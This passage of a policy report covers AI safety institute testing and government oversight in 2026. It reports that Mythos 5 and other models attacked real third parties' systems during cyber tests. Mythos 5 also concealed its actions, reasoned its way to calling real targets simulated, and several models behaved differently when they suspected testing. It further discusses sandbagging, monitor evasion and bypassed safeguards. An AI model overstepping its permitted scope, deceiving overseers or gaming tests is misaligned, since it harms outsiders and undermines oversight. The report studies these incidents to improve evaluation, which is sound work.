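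On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It described this as the first phase, so some tests remained suspended and some security work was unfinished. In August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that staff might have missed, but by late October its blog had no post devoted to that audit. An independent review by METR was also still to come.

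The disruption lasted about nine weeks. UK AISI could still run other tests during that time, such as its simulations of how GPT-6 Astra behaves. But the pause may be one reason it had published no separate report on that model's cyber abilities by late October.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in the analysis UK AISI published on 23 October.

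When an agent's working memory is full, it continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a language model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the situation.

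With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to do so in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, that fell to three of 25. Better information changed the model's answers about the attack far more than its actions, so an honest mistake can't be the whole explanation.

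Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In another, the model reasoned that a fair exercise must have a reliable solution, so the designers must control the maintainer. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

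Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is limited evidence of motivated reasoning, because the maintainer was real. A model arguing for the truth had good evidence available, so invalid arguments would tend to support the false conclusion anyway. Other results are more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it got further into the task, without finding evidence to support this.

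The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, but could not check this without more information about Anthropic's training. They also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

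A larger set of 100 simulated scenarios produced a similar pattern. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. Test awareness may partly explain the newer Anthropic models' low rates. They raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5 also never delivered code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might do worse where an attack is easier.

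### The developers' own incidents

Anthropic had already disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to third parties' systems during cyber tests. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The partner told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

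Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a batch that also had access, and staff found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, while collecting records for METR. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The explanations largely agree. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic also found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and saw similar problems in other Claude models. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but the agent in the British test had tried to disguise what it had done. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reviewed the British incident and judged the behaviour severe. The two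 reviews of that incident are not entirely independent, because the teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked.

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported incidents in which their models, like Anthropic's, acted against outside systems. According to Obsolete, the security firm Irregular caused one of OpenAI's incidents by accidentally giving models internet access during a test. In October, agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

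### How much the incident proves

UK AISI's planned tests of misbehaviour had all used simulations, because an institute can't deliberately run such tests on strangers. The July records show what agents did to real people. One case is enough to prove that such behaviour is possible, but the records can't show how common it is. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), but these runs came from one exercise with the filters off, and some had faulty instructions. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. The usual statistical margin, about 11% to 35%, therefore understates the uncertainty.

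The incident offers a rough check on the simulations. On the real internet, Mythos 5 went out of bounds much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 3% of its runs, and the two models ranked in the same order in the simulations. This is some reason to think that simulated misconduct can indicate real misconduct. But the researchers modelled the scenarios on the incident, and two models are too few to establish how well the simulations predict behaviour.

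### Realism and containment

An agent without internet access may fail only because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could download, and the test would then understate its ability. The institute could reduce this problem by storing approved tools inside the range. It could also run the same tasks with and without a tightly controlled internet connection to measure how much the restriction lowers scores.

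Simulating the internet protects outsiders but may reveal the test to the model. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main reconstruction of the incident. Telling the model that it is in a sealed environment is also risky, because if the seal fails, as it did in Anthropic's cases, the model already has a reason to dismiss signs that its targets are real. Containment therefore has to work whether or not the model believes its targets are real.

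Live monitoring would let testers keep some connection to the outside world, but it has weaknesses. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitoring software would probably not have flagged the model's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look legitimate. A monitor that checks network traffic does not depend on the model's explanation of its actions, and unusual traffic exposed the July attacks. If testers block an action, they also never learn how far the model would have gone. An explicit rule against involving outsiders has a similar drawback, because the test then measures whether the model obeys the rule instead of what it does without one.

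The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in the test and gained nothing from it. An institute can therefore reasonably accept a less accurate measurement when the alternative puts strangers at risk. Testers can still make the target network more realistic without involving outsiders. In December, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy on their own. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that UK AISI had hardened against attack and built without a planned way in.

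## How findings reach developers' safety frameworks

An institute can tell a developer that its model can attack a company's network or that its filters fail, but the developer decides how to respond. Most leading developers have written a risk framework to guide such decisions. A finding is most likely to matter if it shows that a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds or that a promised precaution doesn't work.

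### From a tracked danger to a precaution

The first frameworks predate the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that the UK encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit that November. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies formally committed to publishing such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

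Each framework links a danger, such as help with biological weapons, to an ability the company tests for and to precautions, such as adding filters or guarding the model's weights more closely.

The table simplifies the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and in December Anthropic still listed it as the newest version.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if | What Anthropic plans to do |
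|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | it significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use them | Maintain its filters, access controls and protection against theft |
| New kinds of such weapons | it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
| Sabotage by the model itself | people rely on it so heavily that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it |
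| Automated research | it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or automation doubles the speed of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, improve security and get an outside review |

The policy defines a doubling of speed as two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Two years' progress in one would then be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, a much higher bar than doubling the yearly gain to 18 times.

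Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to take precautions that would reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the model is safe. But an institute that finds a model has crossed a threshold can no longer assume that the policy requires Anthropic to stop.

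OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". It tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyber-security and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the company had not yet specified the precautions for Critical models when it published the framework. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

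Executives make the final decisions. OpenAI said when it updated its framework that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, see the assessment afterwards. They must approve it only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Neither company gives a government institute a formal role in the decision.

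### Where the institutes' tests fit

The institutes' tests match some thresholds much better than others. UK AISI has published most about cyber-attacks, and those results clearly apply to OpenAI's cyber threshold. Anthropic's table has no cyber threshold, but the company still restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. This suggests that a danger can affect a release even without a threshold of its own.

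Findings about how a model behaves are harder to place in OpenAI's framework, because its three tracked categories concern what a model can do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI put problems such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) and getting around safety mechanisms in a separate research category because it could not yet assess them adequately. A finding that a model attacks strangers' software unprompted would therefore not by itself cross one of OpenAI's thresholds. It would count under Anthropic's framework, which has a threshold for sabotage, although the company mainly commits to reporting on the problem.

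Experiments with people best suit Anthropic's first biological threshold, because it concerns roughly the kind of novice who took part in Active Site's laboratory trial. The second threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. None of the published trials covered earlier tested such a team, and recruiting enough teams like this for a controlled experiment would be very difficult.

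An outside tester would have even more trouble assessing the threshold for automated research, which depends on Anthropic's staff, costs and pace of progress as well as on the model. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage so that the decision would not rest on those judgements alone.

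Institutes could also help developers find faults in their own tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company also finished one round of testing three days late, and it later extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing. An institute that tests the same model separately could notice that the company's scores are too low, if it has enough time to test more thoroughly.

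### Private reports, shared tools and safety cases

Findings reach developers most directly through private reports before a model's release. If an institute explains how it got past a filter, the developer can repair the filter without first deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. UK AISI has extended this work to the monitors that frontier companies use inside their own organisations, and in July 2026 it described early lessons from attacks on them.

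Testing software spreads the institute's methods more widely. UK AISI released Inspect, its system for giving models tasks and scoring the results, in April 2024, and added dozens of ready-made tests that November. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which it offers as a model for any organisation building its own testing platform. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. When a developer and an institute use the same software, they can more easily find out why their scores differ, though they may still disagree about which score is dangerous. UK AISI also uses a developer's tool, building its sabotage tests on Anthropic's Petri.

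UK AISI has also tried to improve how developers argue from evidence to a decision. In 2024 it began publishing work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular use and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. The institute's publications include a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and an example covering safeguards against misuse.

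To argue that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, a developer has to identify the main ways the ability could cause harm and test the skills each one requires. It must also show that the model still failed after testers got the best performance they could from it. A weakness in any step weakens the conclusion. This argument has become much harder to make in cyber-security, because several models have now completed a simulated attack from start to finish. Developers of such models have to rely on safeguards instead, and UK AISI's specialists have bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested.

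Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. This one's argument about harmful behaviour by Anthropic's models has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model misbehaved in certain situations. The report also includes an assessment of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

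Separating the claims makes it easier to see which ones a new finding affects. UK AISI's sabotage tests help show whether a model has harmful tendencies, and its attacks on internal monitors help show whether a company would notice them. If UK AISI found a way past Anthropic's monitors, the claim about precautions would need revision even if the model had behaved well in every test.

### Three system cards

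Developers' public use of an institute's findings is easiest to see in system cards. In 2024, Anthropic's card for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's card for o1 mentioned the joint British and American tests, but readers couldn't learn the results until the institutes published their own reports. OpenAI decided for itself what o1's abilities meant under its framework.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra contains much more, including UK AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside software in up to 12% of simulations. The result was unflattering, though less so than the 29.2% reported after the institute's separate publication later that month.

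This finding did not determine whether Astra had crossed the cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Government testers may have been among the experts, but OpenAI's own tests seem to have prompted the decision.

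The Astra card describes what UK AISI tested and found, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The most obvious remedy was to tell the agent explicitly to leave outsiders alone, and whoever deploys the model can do that after release. A developer could therefore take the finding seriously without delaying the launch.

### The October 2026 paper on best practice

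On 12 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a set of proposals for the whole industry. It draws on three years of testing to set out the technical practices and controls that AISI staff considered most urgent. The main gap, they said, is that models have advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to oversee them and manage risk. This is a particular problem because risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

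A test shortly before release comes too late for such risks, so UK AISI asked for new controls that cover development itself. It plans to work them out with developers, other governments and its American counterpart, and the results could later inform formal technical standards. The work follows the prime minister's commitment on 22 September to seek principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems, with appropriate transparency.

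UK AISI wrote in its paper that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The paper came out on the same day that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was due to argue that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The two positions are compatible, because ministers can propose laws while the institute gives technical advice. The paper is not binding, so it will have an effect only if companies adopt its practices or a government turns them into rules.

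Some companies were already moving in this direction. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than an aircraft's. If OpenAI adopts similar practices now, that alone won't show it was following UK AISI's advice.

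### Has a finding changed a release?

UK AISI and the British government say the institute's findings influence developers. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* credits the institute's work with strengthening safeguards in real systems and helping companies decide what to release. The evidence that it has strengthened safeguards is fairly good. Anthropic changed its defences after government testers attacked them, and UK AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. It is less clear how many of those vulnerabilities developers fixed, or how many they would have found without help.

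The time UK AISI's specialists needed to break a model's safeguards rose 40-fold, and the institute's advice may have contributed to that rise. But developers were also training their models to resist attacks, running their own tests and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, so the trend doesn't show how much the institute contributed.

A finding can also change how a developer works without affecting a release. After UK AISI reported Mythos 5's attacks on real people in July 2026, Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its controls. Mythos 5 was already available to selected organisations, and the report did not lead the company to withdraw it.

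There appears to be no public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's finding. The closest example is from June 2026, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign users from accessing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to tighten the models' safeguards. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had raised the concerns, so CAISI's testers may have supplied the evidence, but nobody has shown that they did. The government also had to restrict access to get this result, which suggests a private report might not have been enough.

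The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that institutes never affect a release. A company has little reason to announce that a government found a serious flaw in its product a week before launch. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the model may come out on schedule and outsiders will see no difference. The institutes also keep much of their work confidential. To show their influence, they could publish the original result, the developer's change and a second test of the repaired model, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

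Such a record could also show when a finding had no effect. A developer might reasonably disagree with an institute about whether an attack is realistic or a repair is worthwhile. At present, readers can rarely tell whether a company considered a warning and disagreed with it or ignored it.

### Credit without control

Critics can object that voluntary testing benefits a developer even if the developer ignores the results. The company can announce that a government institute examined its model, as OpenAI did with o1, and customers may mistake this for approval. In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised UK AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament,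 to decide which risks society should accept.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the related criticism that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in audits elsewhere, such as extensive use of a company's non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Customers would learn much more from an assurance level than from a statement that an institute had tested a model.

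UK AISI replies that it has never offered certification and that developers remain responsible for their releases. In its 2024 account of its methods, the institute argued that outside tests still encourage companies to work harder on safety and help governments prepare. The point about preparation is more convincing, because ministers can use a finding even if the developer ignores it. But the institute publishes its disclaimers in its own documents, and a customer who reads only the developer's system card may never see them.

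Developers see outside assessment as a supplement to their own work. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), holds that the right kind of outside assessment depends partly on how close a model is to a threshold and what expertise the company already has. This is a sensible way to use scarce testers, but it leaves the company to judge how close the model is, which an outsider ought to check.

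Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company explained that it could not publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR's access partly answers the complaint about non-public information, though Anthropic chose the evaluator and still makes the decisions. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

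METR is a private non-profit, so its access does not extend to government institutes. The institutes have other advantages, since they don't depend on developers for income and can use secret intelligence about attackers. But they depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives them a reason to avoid public disputes. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described UK AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

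The institutes could reduce unearned credit by publishing a short statement on the day of each release, listing the areas they tested, the access they had and any serious concerns that remained. Developers could link to it from their system cards.

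## How findings reach government rules and standards

Governments can turn test results that developers could otherwise ignore into rules. In the United States, the main attempt is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It links government review of a new model to the model's performance on a classified cyber test. Most other attempts are public documents, such as guidance from NIST, a European code of practice and a Californian law. Several were finished before the institutes had much evidence to offer.

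### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-security agency CISA 60 days to set up the scheme in section 3 of the order. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process, which is a secret way of measuring a model's advanced cyber abilities.
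2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
5. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
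6. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order leaves the NSA director's exact role a little unclear. It has the agencies determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director, which could mean setting the threshold, deciding which models meet it, or both. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads the order as giving the NSA the final decision, and calls it significant that an intelligence agency will lead the evaluation of commercial models.

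The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come weeks or months before its public release. Some news reports mistakenly counted from the public release. The earlier date helps defenders, because the government sees the model before anyone else outside the company. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

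The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major companies decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money, so the agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets.

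Ropes & Gray expects companies to feel pressure to join the scheme even though it is voluntary. If most large developers take part, customers and courts may come to treat participation as normal care, and a company that stays out could look negligent. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. Foreign companies have another reason to hesitate, because their governments may object to them giving an unreleased model to an American signals intelligence agency.

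### CAISI's small formal role

The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions CAISI's parent agency, NIST, once in section 3, where it requires the agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST. NIST is not among those the NSA director must consult about the determination.

The omission was surprising because CAISI already had access agreements with the main American developers and could test their models in classified facilities. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. Only a week earlier, OpenAI had called for strengthening CAISI. The argument for the NSA is that setting a cyber threshold depends on knowing how real intruders work and which American systems are exposed, and the NSA knows more about both.

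CAISI could still contribute informally, since the order allows coordination with other agencies and CAISI has run a taskforce with the NSA since 2024. But the benchmark behind the most important American rule on frontier models is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any of CAISI's tasks or whether CAISI's results from testing those models helped set the threshold.

### Restrictions before there was a threshold

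The government restricted models from two companies in June, well before the agencies' 1 August deadline. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Department of Commerce directive. The company said the government had not specified its national security concerns, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The directive was aimed at foreign users, but PBS described the models as disabled, so other users seem to have lost access too.

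Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

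A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had previewed the model's abilities, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In effect, the agencies used an earlier model, Mythos, as the threshold until they had a proper one. UK AISI had published its cyber results for Mythos Preview two months earlier, but Anthropic had also published its own, and nobody has said which tests the officials relied on.

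These episodes make the order's promise of a voluntary scheme less reassuring, because a developer that had just watched the government force a competitor to withdraw its models could hardly treat a White House request as optional. Section 3 cannot itself create a licence, but the order leaves the departments' other legal powers intact. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggests that Congress consider the Anthropic suspension as a separate approach from the order's and examine how it affects companies' compliance.

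### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline and were discussing next steps, Stanciuc reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta the same day. The framework will apply only to closed models, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

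The exemption for open models probably reflects competition with China. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA, so a review of open models would mostly delay American ones, such as those from Meta and Nvidia. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary framework that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. He wanted a predictable process set out in law.

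The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. Testing before release matters more for open models because developers cannot recall them. American open models may currently be too weak at hacking to reach the threshold, in which case the exemption has little effect. If they improve enough to reach it, the government will be exempting the models for which its review matters most.

The government has kept most of the framework secret. It had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records. These revealed only a small part of the framework, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information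 on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

It is therefore unclear whether the NSA has designated any models, or which ones. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate, since OpenAI judged that it met the company's highest cyber threshold. But the NSA's threshold could be quite different, and nobody can compare the two because neither the tests nor the results are available.

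### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies announced a broader agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it (some reports list xAI as SpaceX). Unlike the August framework, it includes two leading American developers of open models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

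The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from entering systems without authorization. External auditors are to check that these controls work, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review internal reports on them. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the agreement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

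The companies had no deadlines until December, when they met the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then promised:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
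| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee |

The companies will have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

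None of the reported terms gives CAISI a role. CAISI could define what a competent audit should include, and NIST's guidance on evaluation would be a reasonable starting point. Without such a definition, a company could satisfy the commitment with an auditor who ran only a few easy tests.

The promise about hacking is clearly a response to events over the summer, when agents from several companies broke into outside systems. Duball traces the push for new safety measures to an attack by OpenAI's models on the software company Hugging Face. UK AISI's account of its own July incident added to the evidence. But these were accidents during tests, and most of them happened outside the institutes, so incident reports did more to prompt the promise than any planned government evaluation.

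### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. It came amid worries that advanced models could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

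Three weeks later, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI publish. A press release from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), treats the halt as a fact, but the letter itself, *CAISI Letter* (2026), refers to "reports" of a directive. The letter cites the Wall Street Journal article as its source, so it is not independent confirmation, and there appears to be no public copy of an order.

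CAISI's publications show that any pause was short or partial. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on 23 July. The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, and CAISI published its report on GLM-5.3 in September. These assessments also included new results for American models. For example, UK AISI / CAISI reported that four closed models had by then completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

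The model evaluations on NIST's list cannot show that the reported instruction changed anything. All those since June concern Chinese models, but CAISI's last full report on an American model was the joint test of o1 in December 2024, 18 months before the instruction. The list is consistent with there having been no instruction, with one that applied only to American models, or with one that the White House relaxed when Chinese models became a concern.

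In November, the Associated Press again reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That claim is too broad if research includes guidance, because NIST lists two later items under the center's new name, a draft on measuring uplift and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The claim is closer to the truth for evaluations of particular models, since NIST lists none after the mid-September assessment of GLM-5.3.

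Officials probably did give some instruction in June, since a major newspaper had several details of it and the White House did not deny them. But the instruction did not stop CAISI from publishing on Chinese models, and its exact terms are unknown. Budd argued for publication on the grounds that companies use these reports to avoid unsafe models and outside researchers build on them. The same argument applies to American models, which far more American companies use.

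### One agency as author and judge

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the strongest criticism of the executive order, which is that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a fault, no qualified outsider can find it. Liu also points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that the government leaves out cannot tell why.

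Japan's first test of GLM-5.3 used the wrong settings, which shows the danger of undetected faults. When CAISI published its scores, other institutes could run the same public test and compare results. Nobody can do that with a classified test, however carefully the NSA may check its own work.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense use federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are non-profit organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the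 partners do.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of developers' training data. Realistic tasks may also contain unpatched flaws or reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers. A precise public threshold would let a developer adjust a model to score just below it. Even a list of covered models could help a foreign intelligence service decide which ones to steal.

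These reasons justify keeping the tasks secret much more than keeping the whole scheme secret. The government could describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their frameworks, without disclosing any tasks. It could also publish how many models it has reviewed and how long the reviews took. The list of covered models is probably not much of a secret from foreign intelligence services, since developers advertise their models' cyber abilities.

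Liu's proposal is attractive mainly because it is compatible with secret tests. Its weakness is that the assessors would depend for much of their funding on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers. An assessor from another department, such as CAISI, would be more independent of the NSA, although CAISI's staff reportedly now answer informally to the White House, which weakens its claim to independence. Outside review would also take time, and the whole window is only 30 days, so it would make more sense for outsiders to check the benchmark once or twice a year than to review every model.

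### NIST's public guidance

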